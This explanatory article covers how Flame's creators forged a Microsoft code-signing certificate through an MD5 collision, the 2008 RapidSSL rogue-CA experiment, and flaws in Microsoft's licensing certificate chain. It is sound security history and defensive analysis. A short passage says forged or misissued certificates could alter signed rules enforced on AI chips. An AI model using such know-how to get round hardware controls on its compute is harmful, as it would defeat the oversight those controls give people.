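# Flame's forged Microsoft certificate, the hijacking of Windows Update, and signed rules for AI chips

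## How Windows checked that an update came from Microsoft

Flame was an espionage program for Windows computers, which security researchers exposed in May 2012. After infecting one machine in an organisation, it could spread to others on the same network by posing as an update from Microsoft. Even fully patched Windows 7 computers installed the fake update without a warning, because it carried a valid digital signature whose certificates led back to Microsoft's root key. Flame's creators had made that signature with a certificate they forged by exploiting a weakness in MD5, a hash function from 1991. According to Trail of Bits' *Analyzing the MD5 collision in Flame* (2012), this was the first such attack discovered in real use.

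*The Flame*, a set of questions and answers that the Russian security company Kaspersky published on 28 May 2012, suggested that the infections might come from a "zero-day", a software flaw with no patch yet. A week later, Kaspersky's *‘Gadget’ in the middle* traced them to a signed 28-kilobyte program inside a fake Windows update. The discovery worried people well beyond Flame's targets. About 900 million computers got their updates from Microsoft's service, according to Mikko Hyppönen's *Microsoft Update and The Nightmare Scenario* (2012), and antivirus researchers had long feared malware that could imitate it.

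### Who found Flame, and whom it watched

Three groups announced the discovery of Flame at almost the same time. Iran's computer emergency response team, the Maher center, was first. Kaspersky's *The Roof Is on Fire* dates the center's notice to Sunday 27 May, although the Maher center's *Identification of a New Targeted Cyber-Attack* (2012) is dated the 28th. Kaspersky and CrySyS Lab, a research group at the Budapest University of Technology and Economics, followed on the Monday. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, had asked Kaspersky to find a different program, which was deleting data across the Middle East, and Kaspersky found Flame during the search. None of the 43 antivirus products that the Maher center tried could detect any part of Flame.

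Flame was unusually big for malware, at nearly 20 megabytes with all its modules, and its operators could add modules to a machine after infecting it. It logged keystrokes, listened to network traffic, recorded conversations through the microphone, and took screenshots when a program of interest, such as a messaging application, was open. It could also collect information about nearby Bluetooth devices. *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware* (Fillinger and Stevens, 2015) also lists webcam video and Skype conversations. The operators seem to have been especially interested in AutoCAD drawings, which engineers use for technical designs.

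Most of the victims were in the Middle East, and more were in Iran than in any other country. They included government bodies, private companies, universities and individuals. *The threat from Flamer* (2012), from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, cites antivirus companies' early estimates of 100 to 1,000 computers, which were probably too low by a factor of ten or more. The operators had forgotten to delete the logs on one of their control servers, and Kaspersky's *Full Analysis of Flame’s Command & Control servers* counts 5,377 internet addresses that connected to it in about a week, including 3,702 in Iran and 1,280 in Sudan. An address does not correspond exactly to one machine, but there were several such servers, and Kaspersky's revised estimate was more than 10,000 victims.

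Flame's age is harder to determine because its developers gave the files false dates from the 1990s. Kaspersky was sure that it was circulating by February or March 2010. CrySyS Lab's *sKyWIper (a.k.a. Flame a.k.a. Flamer)* (2012) suggests that it may have been active for five to eight years, partly because a file with the same name as one of its main components had appeared in Europe in December 2007. Comments in the server code date back to December 2006.

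Kaspersky and CrySyS Lab both inferred from Flame's complexity and targets that a state had made it, though Kaspersky added that nothing in the code pointed to a particular one. Unnamed Western officials described Flame as a joint project of the United States and Israel, according to a Washington Post article of June 2012 by Nakashima, Miller and Tate, *U.S., Israel developed Flame computer virus to slow Iranian nuclear efforts*. The officials said it was part of a classified effort called Olympic Games and was meant to map and monitor Iranian networks in preparation for sabotage of the nuclear programme. ENISA had cautioned a little earlier that attackers can plant false traces, and did not rule out organised crime. The evidence for a state is still strong, but the attribution to the United States and Israel rests mainly on the Post's anonymous sources, with some support from technical links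 that Kaspersky later found between Flame's developers and those of Stuxnet, the program that had attacked Iran's nuclear facilities.

### What a signature covers

A digital signature depends on a pair of keys. The signer keeps one private and publishes the other, and anyone with the public key can check that a signature came from the holder of the private key. Because the arithmetic works on a short number rather than a whole program, the signer first puts the data through a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length called the digest, and then signs the digest. MD5 produces 128-bit digests, and SHA-256, a newer function, produces 256-bit ones. To check a signed file, a computer calculates the digest of the file it received and tests the signature against it.

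The signature therefore covers only the digest. If two files share a digest, a signature on one is also valid for the other, and checking the signature cannot tell them apart. Such pairs must exist because there are far more possible files than digests, so the scheme is secure only if nobody can find a pair that an attacker could use.

That is harder when the attacker has less freedom. In a collision attack, the attacker looks for any two inputs with the same digest. A chosen-prefix collision is harder because the attacker first writes two different beginnings, then must find data to add to each that makes the digests match. In a second-preimage attack, one input already exists, and the attacker must find another with the same digest. The table shows how many trials each attack takes by brute force against a hash function with no weaknesses.

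| Attack | Digest of n bits | MD5 (n = 128) | SHA-256 (n = 256) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 2^(n/2) | 2^64 | 2^128 |
| Chosen-prefix collision | slightly above 2^(n/2) | about 2^65 | about 2^129 |
| Second preimage | 2^n | 2^128 | 2^256 |

The figures for collisions and second preimages follow the formulas in *Attacks on Cryptographic Hashes in Internet Protocols* (Hoffman and Schneier, 2005). The MD5 figure for a chosen-prefix collision, 2^64.85, comes from Fillinger and Stevens. Finding a collision in an n-bit hash takes only about 2^(n/2) trials because an attacker can compare each hash with every other. N hashes make about N²/2 pairs, and each pair matches with a probability of 1 in 2^n, so a match becomes likely once N² is about as large as 2^n. A second preimage has to match one fixed hash, so each trial gives only one chance of a match and the search takes about 2^n trials.

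A million machines, each computing a billion MD5 digests a second, would complete 2^64 trials in about five hours but would need about 10^16 years for 2^128.

MD5 has weaknesses that make collisions far easier to find than the table suggests. Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues presented the first real MD5 collisions in 2004. Hoffman and Schneier report that by early 2005 another researcher could produce one in eight hours on a single 1.6-gigahertz computer. A processor of that speed runs through roughly 2^45 clock cycles in eight hours, far too few for 2^64 trials.

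These early collisions were awkward to exploit because the two inputs had to be identical except for a stretch of random-looking bits in the middle, which is of little use to someone who wants one harmless document and one harmful one. Chosen-prefix collisions, which Marc Stevens and colleagues published for MD5 in 2007, removed that limit. Fillinger and Stevens write the two inputs as P‖C‖S and P′‖C′‖S, where ‖ means "followed by". The attacker chooses the beginnings P and P′ and computes the short blocks C and C′, and S is any ending that both inputs share. MD5 reads its input in blocks of 512 bits and carries a 128-bit intermediate value from each block to the next. C and C′ make the two intermediate values equal, and they stay equal while MD5 reads identical data, so the shared ending requires no extra computation to find a collision. The attacker still has to hide C and C′ in some part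 of each document that nobody reads.

### Who chooses what gets signed

Hoffman and Schneier illustrate the danger with a contractor who prepares two versions of a contract with the same digest, one promising $10 for a job and the other $10,000. The customer signs the $10 version, and the contractor moves the signature to the $10,000 version, where it still verifies.

The contractor wrote both versions, so needed only a collision. If the customer had written the contract without the contractor's input, the contractor would have controlled only the other version and would have needed a second preimage. This distinction matters for Flame. An attacker who can get a signer to sign material the attacker devised needs only a collision, which takes little computation to find for MD5. Otherwise the attacker needs a second preimage, and every practical attack on MD5 that Hoffman and Schneier knew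 of was a collision attack.

The attacker must also compute the colliding data before the signer signs, and so has to predict anything the signer will add, such as a serial number or a date. Hoffman and Schneier therefore advised certificate issuers to make part of the serial number unpredictable.

The cheated customer in the example can produce the original contract in their defence and point out that two documents do not end up with the same digest by accident. But when a computer installs signed updates automatically, nobody is there to make that argument.

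The two authors disagreed about how urgent this was. Schneier wanted everyone to start moving to SHA-256 immediately. Hoffman thought that might be unwise, partly because collisions had not yet had any discernible effect in the real world, but said a practical attack would change his mind. Both wanted protocols that could switch to a new hash function when needed.

### Certificates and chains

A valid signature shows that the holder of a certain private key signed the data, but not who that holder is. A certificate identifies the holder through a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a named party and may be used for stated purposes. The body or server that signs the certificate is a certificate authority, or CA. A CA routinely signs what other people send in, so it is in much the same position as the customer with the contract.

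Windows uses certificates in a format called X.509. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Certificate and Certificate Revocation List (CRL) Profile* (Cooper, Santesson and colleagues, 2008) sets out the rules for using this format on the internet. Each certificate contains the names of its issuer and owner, the owner's public key, a serial number, start and end dates, and usually some further fields called extensions. The CA signs a digest of all these fields.

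The CA's own key needs vouching for as well, so certificates form chains. A chain has to stop somewhere, and it stops at a trust anchor: a public key that the device accepts without further proof, generally because the maker put it there. A simple chain for a Windows update has three links, each of them a signature:

```
Microsoft root key (trust anchor, already in Windows)
        |
        |  signs
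        v
Certificate of an intermediate CA
        |
        |  signs
        v
Code-signing certificate
        |
        |  signs
        v
Update file
```

Windows checks the chain from the bottom up. It uses the public key in the code-signing certificate to check the signature on the file, then the intermediate CA's key to check the signature on that certificate, and so on up to a key it already holds. The file passes if every signature is valid and the certificates permit this use. Windows does these calculations on data that arrives with the file, and nobody at Microsoft confirms having signed the update, so one forged certificate anywhere in the chain is enough to make someone else's file pass as Microsoft's.

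Two kinds of extension limit what a certificate can do, and both played a part in Flame. The extended key usage field, or EKU, lists the purposes for which a key is valid, such as signing code or identifying a web server. If the field is present, software must not accept the key for anything else. *X.509 Certificate Extended Key Usage (EKU) for Configuration, Updates, and Safety-Critical Communication*, by Brockhaus and Goltzsche, explains that if nobody restricts the purpose, a system may apply for a certificate for one task and use it for another that it has no right to perform. The paper defines separate purposes for signing update packages and for signing the files that change a device's trust anchors, because whoever can change the trust anchors controls every later check.

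An issuer can also mark an extension as critical. Software that doesn't understand a critical extension must reject the whole certificate, because the extension might contain a restriction that matters. Microsoft's licensing certificates carried such an extension. Windows Vista and later versions followed the rule and rejected the certificates for signing code, but older versions accepted them. Microsoft's *Flame malware collision attack explained* (2012) identifies the extension as the reason Flame's creators needed a forgery.

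### Stolen keys, misissued certificates and forged certificates

Malware can acquire a valid signature that it should not have in several ways, and the repair differs from one to the next.

The simplest way to get around a signature check is to steal a private key. The certificate is genuine and its limits are correct, but the wrong person is using the key. CrySyS Lab lists drivers from Stuxnet and Duqu, a related spying program, that carried valid signatures in the names of the hardware companies Realtek, JMicron and C-Media. The usual explanation is that somebody stole the companies' keys. The remedy is to revoke the stolen key's certificate, which means withdrawing trust from it before it expires.

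A misissued certificate need not involve theft. The certificate authority did sign it for the party that applied, but it gives that party powers it should not have. Microsoft's licensing service for Terminal Server, its remote-desktop product, issued such certificates to ordinary business customers. *Analyzing the MD5 collision in Flame*, a slide deck by Trail of Bits co-founder Alex Sotirov, shows that one of these certificates could sign code as Microsoft on Windows XP without any cryptographic attack. Revoking one achieves little while the service keeps issuing more, so the issuer has to change what it issues.

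A forged certificate is one that the CA never signed. The attacker gets the CA to sign a harmless-looking certificate, the sibling, and copies the signature to a second certificate with different contents but the same digest. The CA's records show only the sibling. The CA's private key stays secret, so guarding it better would not have helped. The CA has to stop signing with the broken hash function, and devices have to stop accepting signatures already made with it, or at least those from that CA.

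Flame's certificate was forged, but the forgery was useful only because licensing certificates had been misissued with the power to sign code. The collision removed the critical extension that made newer versions of Windows reject these certificates.

AI chips may one day rely on the same kind of check. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes enclosing AI chips together with a small processor whose firmware could enforce rules on what the chips do. If new rules arrive as signed updates, that processor will have to check that they are genuine by following a chain of signatures back to a key it already holds. Anyone who could forge a certificate in that chain, or obtain one issued by mistake, could change the rules without touching the hardware.

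## The 2008 experiment that forged a certificate authority

More than three years before Flame was discovered, researchers announced publicly that they had used an MD5 collision to forge a certificate. *MD5 considered harmful today* (Sotirov, Stevens and colleagues, 2008) describes how they got a commercial certificate authority (CA) to sign an ordinary website certificate, then copied the signature to a second certificate with the same MD5 hash, which made them a CA themselves. They could have used it to impersonate any secure website to all the common browsers. The major public CAs stopped using MD5 within weeks, but Microsoft's licensing service did not, and Flame's creators later got their signature from that service.

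### Why the first collisions seemed harmless

Many practitioners dismissed the 2004 collisions of Wang and colleagues as "practically irrelevant" because an attacker could vary only 128 random-looking bytes, according to *Attacking Hash Functions*, a web page written to refute that view.

One way around the limit was to put both messages in both files. *Attacks on hash functions and applications* (Stevens, 2012) describes pairs of PostScript documents that do this. PostScript files can contain instructions, so the colliding bytes determine which message each file shows. Anyone who looks at the raw file can easily spot the trick, because the hidden message is there too.

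Colliding bytes are easier to hide in a certificate, because an RSA public key consists mostly of a modulus, a long number that is the product of two secret primes and looks random anyway. In 2005 Arjen Lenstra, Benne de Weger and Wang hid the colliding bytes in the modulus and produced two certificates with different keys and the same signature. But the owner's name comes before the key, in the part that had to be identical, so both certificates were in the same name.

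In 2007, Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger published chosen-prefix collisions, which allowed the names on the two certificates to differ too. In principle, an attacker could then get a certificate in their own name and move its signature to one in a bank's name.

Two obstacles remained in attacking a real CA. The collision took up 11 blocks of 512 bits, and a secure modulus needed five more. The resulting key was 8,192 bits long, and CAs might refuse anything above 2,048. The attacker also had to know, about a day in advance, the serial number and dates that the CA would insert. Stevens, Sotirov and colleagues recall in *Short Chosen-Prefix Collisions for MD5* that the assumption that an attacker could know these "sounded preposterous". Some CAs kept using MD5 because they thought the obstacles were too great, and others did not know of the danger.

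### A CA with predictable serial numbers

In July 2008 the group started looking for a CA that would make the attack possible. They collected more than 100,000 website certificates, about 30,000 of which came from CAs that Firefox trusted. About 9,000 of those 30,000 had MD5 signatures, and RapidSSL had issued 97% of the MD5-signed ones. Five other CAs had signed with MD5 that year.

RapidSSL's system was fully automatic. A certificate's validity began exactly six seconds after the customer clicked the last button, so the group could choose the start time to the second. Serial numbers went up by one with each certificate. Nobody could know exactly how many certificates other customers would buy over the next few days, but the number did not vary much.

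### Two certificates with one signature

The group wanted a CA certificate because they could use it to sign certificates for as many websites as they liked. RapidSSL would not have knowingly signed one for them. It marked its customers' certificates "CA = FALSE", which means browsers should reject any certificate signed with the customer's key.

This flag normally comes after the public key. If the collision were in both keys, as in the earlier work, everything after it, including the flag, would have to be the same in both certificates. The group therefore had to fit the forged certificate's entire key and its "CA = TRUE" flag before the collision. They made room by requesting the website certificate for a very long domain name.

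| Position in the signed data | Website certificate, which RapidSSL signed | Forged CA certificate, which RapidSSL never saw |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes 0–499: different beginnings | Serial number 643015; valid for a year and a day from 3 November 2008; long domain name; first 26 bytes of a 2,048-bit modulus | Serial number 65; valid from 31 July to 2 September 2004; name "MD5 Collisions Inc."; complete 1,024-bit key; "CA = TRUE"; start of a comment field |
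| Bytes 500–703: collision data | Next 204 bytes of the modulus | Inside the comment |
| Bytes 704–926: identical | Last 26 bytes of the modulus; RapidSSL's extensions, including "CA = FALSE" | The same bytes, still inside the comment |

The comment field was an old Netscape extension that browsers ignored. RapidSSL's "CA = FALSE" is still in the forged certificate, but software treats it as part of the comment. The group called this leftover data a "tumor". An expert examining the certificate byte by byte would have found it suspicious, but an ordinary user would probably have noticed nothing.

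The website certificate also needed a working key, because RapidSSL required customers to sign their requests with the matching private key. The group therefore had to know the prime factors of a modulus whose first 1,840 bits were already fixed. They tried random 224-bit primes until they found one that could be multiplied by a second prime to give a number beginning with those bits. This took a few minutes on an ordinary PC.

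### Making the collision short enough

A 2,048-bit key had room for only three of the blocks that complete an MD5 collision. Each block removes part of the difference between the two intermediate hash values until none is left. The attacker must first search for short strings of data to add to both beginnings so that the difference has a form the blocks can remove. With fewer blocks, fewer differences are suitable, so the search takes longer.

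With the 2007 method, finding a three-block collision would have taken about 50 days on the group's hardware, and the group could not have predicted a serial number that far ahead. Stevens and colleagues found ways for each block to cancel more of the difference and adapted the search to use them. This cut the average time for the whole collision to less than a day.

The search ran on a cluster of just over 200 PlayStation 3 consoles in Lenstra's laboratory at EPFL, a university in Lausanne. For this kind of arithmetic, one console was about as fast as 40 ordinary processor cores of the time. Sotirov and colleagues report that the search took about 18 hours and that computing the three blocks took another 3 to 10 hours on a quad-core PC. Because the two stages ran on different machines, they could overlap, and three attempts fitted into a 72-hour weekend. Each attempt took roughly 2^51 MD5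 steps, about 10,000 times fewer than brute force would need.

### Four weekends and 657 dollars

On a Thursday night the group would buy a certificate to learn the current serial number, S. RapidSSL usually issued 800 to 1,000 certificates by Sunday night, so they aimed for S + 1000 and computed collisions for that number and a chosen second that night. On Sunday they bought more certificates to push the counter up, ideally reaching S + 999 about 30 seconds before the chosen time. Then they sent the real request. If another customer bought a certificate in those 30 seconds, the attempt failed.

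Every attempt on the first three weekends failed. Some certificates came back with a start time a second late, and other customers' purchases spoiled several attempts. On the fourth weekend, both the serial number and the start time were right.

The certificates cost $657 in total, not counting the consoles or the months of work on the method. RapidSSL charged $45 for each one but allowed 20 free reissues, so each request cost about $2.25. In his thesis, Stevens estimated that repeating the attack would cost about $2,700, including $2,000 to rent enough computing power for a day. At that price, criminals with the right expertise could have carried out the attack, as well as governments.

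The group took care that nobody could misuse their certificate. They gave it an expiry date four years in the past, kept its private key secret, and withheld the details of the improved collision method. They also hid their identities from the company most directly affected until the announcement, because they feared it would ask a court to stop them.

### What the CAs and Microsoft did

VeriSign, which owned RapidSSL, immediately stopped using MD5 for RapidSSL certificates and promised to do the same for all its customers' certificates by the end of January 2009. Microsoft responded on the day of the announcement. In *Information on Microsoft Security Advisory 961509*, Van Horenbeeck (2008) wrote that people had known of attacks on MD5 for some time but had never considered them very practical. In the advisory, Microsoft (2008) told CAs to stop signing new certificates with MD5. It also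 said the problem was not a vulnerability in a Microsoft product and did not significantly increase the risk to customers, since the group had not published its method.

According to CWI, the Amsterdam research institute where Stevens worked, the experiment convinced Microsoft to formally ban the CAs in its root programme from using MD5 signatures, starting on 15 January 2009. Windows trusts these CAs' root keys by default.

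The ban applied to making new signatures, and computers went on accepting MD5 signatures for years. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, set 30 June 2011 as the date its software would stop accepting them. Microsoft (2013) did not announce an update restricting MD5 certificates in Windows until August 2013, and the update covered only certificates under roots in its programme.

Replacing every existing MD5 certificate would have been expensive, and Sotirov and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone else had already carried out the attack, so there was a case for waiting. But they also pointed out that a forger can put any date on a certificate, so an old date does not prove that a certificate is genuine. Revocation was little help either, because browsers checked it using a server address inside the certificate, and the forged certificate had no room for one.

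Computers that accepted MD5 signatures were safe only if every CA they trusted had stopped making them. Stevens notes in *Counter-cryptanalysis* that someone checking a signature cannot know whether this has happened.

### Why random serial numbers block the attack

A CA can stop this attack without replacing its hash function by putting something unpredictable near the start of each certificate. The collision data works only with the exact beginning the attacker computed it for. If the CA inserts a serial number the attacker didn't predict, the hash's intermediate values change and the two digests no longer match. By the time the attacker sees the real serial number, the CA has already signed, and forging a match for the finished certificate would take a second preimage.

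An attacker can still guess a serial number with 20 random bits, but each guess has about a one in a million chance of being right. At RapidSSL's prices, the requests alone would cost about $2.4 million on average, and the attacker would need a new collision for each new start time. The random bits have to come before the collision data, because an attacker could copy any later bits into the forged certificate, just as the group copied RapidSSL's extensions.

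Some CAs already used unpredictable serial numbers in 2008. TC TrustCenter, one of the six that still signed with MD5, replied that the attack would not work against it because its serial numbers were unpredictable and it no longer processed requests automatically. Germany's 2008 rules for legally binding signatures required at least 20 unpredictable bits in the serial numbers of certificates that used SHA-1, MD5's successor. A German official confirmed to Stevens that this requirement was meant to prevent this kind of forgery. Mozilla later required CAs to put randomness in the serial number or the owner's name if they still issued certificates for RSA keys shorter than 2,048 bits.

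Sotirov and colleagues still called such measures "band-aids". A browser can check which hash function the CA used to sign a certificate, but not whether the serial number was unpredictable.

### The licensing service that kept MD5

The 2009 ban did not stop Microsoft's own Terminal Server licensing service from signing certificates with MD5. The root programme is an arrangement between Microsoft and the CAs that apply to join it. The programme's 2015 requirements exclude roots meant for use inside a single organisation. If the 2009 terms were similar, they were aimed at CAs serving the public and would not have made anyone check an internal licensing system.

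Microsoft's *Information regarding MD5 collisions problem* (2008) says that the company had banned its own programmers from using MD5 in "new code", but this ban would not by itself catch a service that was already running. In the same post, Microsoft lists code signing among the main uses of certificates but expects an attack to come through secure websites. Sotirov and colleagues had warned that code signing might be vulnerable too, although they had not investigated it.

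The group published its collision software in June 2009, after the major CAs had stopped using MD5. After Flame's discovery, CWI wrote that any knowledgeable attacker could have used the software against Microsoft's licensing service once it was published, although Flame's creators used a different method of their own. CWI called Microsoft's failure to disallow MD5 in that service "an important oversight".

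For its article *Microsoft 'Oversight' Helped Flame Spread*, TechWeekEurope asked Ronald Cramer, who led CWI's cryptology group, whether Microsoft should have noticed the problem in 2009. Cramer said that he was not blaming anyone, but that common sense would suggest so. He added that if Microsoft had blocked MD5 everywhere, Flame might have spread some other way, but not through these certificates. Microsoft had not responded to a request for comment when the article appeared. Stevens was a little kinder in 2013, writing that Microsoft had put great effort into moving to better hash functions since at least 2008 but had overlooked the licensing service.

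## Licensing certificates that could also sign Windows code

The licensing service that kept using MD5 helped Microsoft enforce licences for Terminal Server, a part of Windows Server that lets people log on from another machine and run programs on the server. It had nothing to do with software updates. Microsoft (2012) named two faults in the service on 3 June, when it first wrote about the certificates: the service used an "older cryptography algorithm", and its certificates could sign code. Other design choices also helped Flame's creators.

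### How a customer got a certificate

A company using Terminal Server needed a client access licence for each person or device that connected. After a grace period of up to 120 days, it also had to run a licence server, a Windows machine that stored and issued these licences. The server could issue only temporary 90-day licences until the company activated it with Microsoft. Enforcement was not very strict. According to Microsoft's *Terminal Server Licensing overview*, the system did not count how many per-user licences were in use.

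Customers activated their licence servers through the Microsoft Clearinghouse, the company's licensing database. They could do this by phone or in a web browser, but the quickest way was to let the server do it over the internet:

1. An administrator opened the activation wizard and entered their own name and the company's.
2. The licence server generated a key pair and put the public key into a certificate signing request, along with the details from the wizard.
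3. The server sent the request to Microsoft and kept the private key.
4. Microsoft's system automatically signed a certificate for the public key and sent it back.
5. The licence server saved the certificate in the Windows registry and used it to identify itself when it later collected licences.

Microsoft's *Terminal Server Licensing and Internet Communication* lists the information the customer sent: the company name, the user's first and last name, and the licence server's name and ID. Microsoft's *Activating a Terminal Server license server* tells customers to activate the server before buying the licences. It seems, then, that anyone with a copy of Windows Server could get a certificate without buying any client licences.

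Microsoft's documentation calls this a "limited-use digital certificate", but the certificate contained no list of permitted uses.

### From the root key to the customer

Four certificates stood above the customer's in the chain. In the table, the holder of each certificate signed the one in the row below. The last column lists the purposes for which Windows would accept each certificate's key, according to an analysis by Ryan Hurst, a former Microsoft employee, on the blog Unmitigated Risk.

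| Certificate | Purposes in its extended key usage (EKU) field | Purposes Windows accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Root Authority | No EKU field | Any |
| Microsoft Enforced Licensing Intermediate PCA | Code signing, licence packs, licence server verification | The same three |
| Microsoft Enforced Licensing Registration Authority CA | Code signing, licence server verification | The same two |
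| Microsoft LSRA PA | No EKU field | Code signing, licence server verification |
| Terminal Services LS (the customer) | No EKU field | Code signing, licence server verification |

The customer's certificate was valid for code signing because of how Windows treats an EKU field in a CA's certificate. The internet standard for X.509 gives little guidance on this beyond a statement that the field will generally appear in certificates at the bottom of a chain. Microsoft decided to treat the list of purposes in a CA's EKU field as a limit on every certificate below it. Windows therefore accepts a key only for the purposes that appear on every list in the chain, or for any purpose if the chain has no lists.

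This rule would have stopped a customer from using a licence certificate to impersonate a bank's website on Windows, because neither Enforced Licensing CA listed website identification. But both CAs listed code signing, and neither certificate below them removed that permission.

### What each fault allowed

Microsoft needed to control the root key for its licensing system so that customers could not make their own licences. It could have created a separate root for this, but it put the licensing CAs under Microsoft Root Authority. Microsoft's *Required trusted root certificates* lists that root as necessary on Windows XP and Server 2003 and trusted for all purposes until the end of 2020. *Flame, certificates, collisions. Oh my* (2012), a post by the cryptographer Matthew Green on the blog Cryptography Engineering, notes that Microsoft used the same root for important work such as signing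 Windows Update packages.

In Unmitigated Risk's *MSRC 2718704 and the Terminal Services Licensing Protocol*, Hurst suggests why Microsoft used a shared root for licensing. Windows could already check whether a chain ended at a Microsoft root, so the licensing software could use that check, and the people who ran Microsoft's existing CAs could run the new one too. Hurst still considers sharing the root the largest mistake in the design. Microsoft could have shared the root and still prevented customers from signing code by limiting the CAs below it to licensing, but a mistake in those limits would affect every Windows computer.

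Microsoft made that mistake when it listed code signing in the CA certificates and put no EKU field in the customers' certificates. Together with the shared root, this let customers sign code as Microsoft on older versions of Windows. The licensing system had no obvious need for code signing. Green thought someone could have missed the problem because it was "a relatively subtle issue".

Green found the use of MD5 harder to excuse. The earliest certificate that Hurst could find in the licensing hierarchy, as reported on Unmitigated Risk, dated from April 1999. But Microsoft Root Authority signed a new certificate for the Intermediate PCA on 10 December 2009, using MD5, almost eleven months after Microsoft's ban for outside CAs took effect. So somebody renewed part of the service after the ban and either chose MD5 again or left an old setting unchanged. Hurst could not explain how this got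 past Microsoft's security reviews.

Some MD5 signatures in the chain were more dangerous than others. The root's own certificate also used MD5, but Green pointed out that the root probably did not sign requests from outsiders, so an attacker had no way to get it to sign half of a colliding pair. Microsoft LSRA PA routinely signed such requests, and its use of MD5 let an attacker forge a certificate with different contents from the one it had signed. If the CAs above it had been limited to licensing, Windows would have applied the same limit to the forgery. The attacker could then have cheated Microsoft out of some licence fees but could not have signed an update.

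As at RapidSSL, an attacker also had to predict the serial number. It combined the number of milliseconds since the CA's server had started, a fixed value and a counter that went up with each certificate, though the serial number of a genuine licence certificate looked random to Hurst when he examined it on Unmitigated Risk. Predictable serial numbers would have done no harm if the hash function had been sound.

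The last condition was that outsiders could enrol. Microsoft said the process "did not require internal access" to its certificate system. Open enrolment is normal for a CA that sells certificates to the public, and it would have been safe if these certificates had been valid only for licensing. Because they could also sign code, open enrolment gave an attacker a code-signing certificate for older Windows and a way to submit one half of a collision. It also let the attacker request several certificates and see how the serial numbers changed.

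Green asked why customers needed to send signing requests. A website owner makes their own key pair so that the CA never learns the private key, but there was little reason to keep a licence key secret from Microsoft. Microsoft could have generated the key pair and sent both keys to the customer, which Green thought would have been easier to build. It would also have prevented the collision attack. Every licence certificate had the same name, "Terminal Services LS", so the public key was apparently the only substantial part that the customer supplied, and the only place where an attacker could put collision data.

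### The Microsoft Hydra extension

The critical extension that made newer versions of Windows reject licence certificates for signing code was called "Microsoft Hydra", after an internal name for Terminal Server. Its value was the text "TLS~BASIC".

CryptoAPI, the part of Windows that checks certificates, did not understand this extension, but before Vista it accepted the certificates anyway.

The extension seems to have been meant for the licensing software, and nothing suggests that Microsoft added it to stop customers from signing code. It protected newer computers only because CryptoAPI did not recognise it. If Microsoft had made CryptoAPI recognise the extension without also restricting code signing, Vista would have accepted the certificates too. An EKU field limited to licence server verification would have expressed the restriction directly, and CryptoAPI could already process EKU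 fields.

The extension was rather carelessly made. Microsoft's *2.2.2.9 X.509 Certificate Extensions* lists five numbered extensions for the licences that a licence server issues, all on a branch of identifiers reserved for Hydra. The extension in the licence server's own certificate used the number of the branch instead of a number within it. Hurst thought this was harmless but took it as a sign that the design had not had much review. The certificate also gave invalid web addresses for its issuer's certificate and for the list of revoked certificates, which suggested to Hurst that nobody was actively managing the CA.

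### Signing code without a collision

On Windows XP and Server 2003, an attacker could sign any program without cryptanalysis by setting up a licence server, activating it and using the private key from their own machine. Windows would follow the certificate chain to Microsoft Root Authority and accept the program as Microsoft's. Microsoft still supported both systems in June 2012 and listed them first among the affected versions in its security advisory (Microsoft, 2012).

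A footnote in the paper by Fillinger and Stevens lists Vista among the Windows versions that an attacker could target directly with a licence certificate. But Microsoft says that Vista rejected these certificates and that only earlier versions accepted them. Microsoft's account is more reliable because the company wrote the software and explained exactly which check failed.

Many customers had such certificates. A Google search could find a few of them in copies of registry data on the public web. The counter in their serial numbers rose from 8 on 23 February 2010 to 959,203 on 9 January 2011. If it went up by one for each certificate, Microsoft issued nearly a million in less than eleven months, and Windows XP would have accepted code signed with any of them.

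An attacker might not have needed to enrol. The genuine certificate that Hurst examined had a 512-bit RSA key. Researchers had factored a key of that length in 1999, so anyone with a copy of such a certificate could have worked out its private key from the public one. Licence servers also kept their private keys in software, with protection that Hurst considered weak, so an intruder could have tried to steal one.

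All the certificates carried the same name, so using a genuine one would not have put the customer's name on the malware. Before Microsoft explained the role of the Hydra extension, Green had passed on a theory that Flame's creators used a collision to hide who they were. A genuine certificate might still have been riskier, since the Clearinghouse kept information about every licence server it activated and Microsoft could perhaps have traced the serial number.

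Microsoft released an emergency update because it feared that others would copy this simpler attack on the older systems. Few attackers could have produced Flame's collision, but many could have activated a licence server, and the details were now public. Many organisations also automatically allowed any program with a Microsoft signature to run, as Green noted, so malware signed with a licence certificate could have got past their controls without a fake update.

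### Which fix would have stopped Flame?

The collision attracted most of the attention, but weak cryptography may not have been the only failure behind Flame's false signature. The table changes one part of the system at a time and shows whether an attacker could still have used the licensing service to sign code as Microsoft. It assumes that the attacker can forge certificates as Flame's creators did, and that everything else stays the same.

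| Single change | Windows XP and Server 2003 | Windows Vista and later |
|---|---|---|
| Put licensing under a separate root that Windows does not trust for code | Stops the attack | Stops the attack |
| Remove code signing from the list in either Enforced Licensing CA certificate | Stops the attack | Stops the attack |
| Limit only the customer's certificate to licensing | Blocks genuine certificates, but not a forged one | Does not stop the forgery |
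| Make older Windows reject unknown critical extensions | Blocks genuine certificates, but not a forged one | No change, since these versions already do so |
| Sign customers' certificates with SHA-1 instead of MD5 | Genuine certificates can still sign code | Stops the attack |
| Use random serial numbers | Genuine certificates can still sign code | Stops the attack |
| Have Microsoft generate the customer's key pair | Genuine certificates can still sign code | Stops the attack |
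| Let only vetted customers enrol | An attacker can still steal or factor a customer's key | An attacker can still send requests from a customer's hacked server |
| Make Windows reject MD5 signatures on certificates below the root | Stops the attack until the service switches to another hash function | Stops the attack |

The cryptographic explanation is reasonable for Vista and Windows 7. Flame's creators needed a forged certificate for those systems, and they could not have made one if Microsoft LSRA PA had used SHA-1, because nobody had published a practical chosen-prefix collision for SHA-1 by 2012. But Microsoft could also have protected these systems without changing the hash function, by removing code signing from a CA's list of permitted uses.

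Changing the hash function would not by itself have stopped Flame on Windows XP. Cramer's point in TechWeekEurope, that Flame could not have used these certificates if Microsoft had blocked MD5, holds for newer computers, but for older ones it depends on how Microsoft blocked it. If Microsoft had only moved the licensing service to SHA-1, Flame could have used a genuine licence certificate on Windows XP. If Windows had refused all MD5 certificates, it would have rejected the genuine ones too, but only until Microsoft reissued them with a newer hash function. Microsoft released an update restricting MD5 certificates in 2013 but did not distribute it through automatic updating until 11 February 2014.

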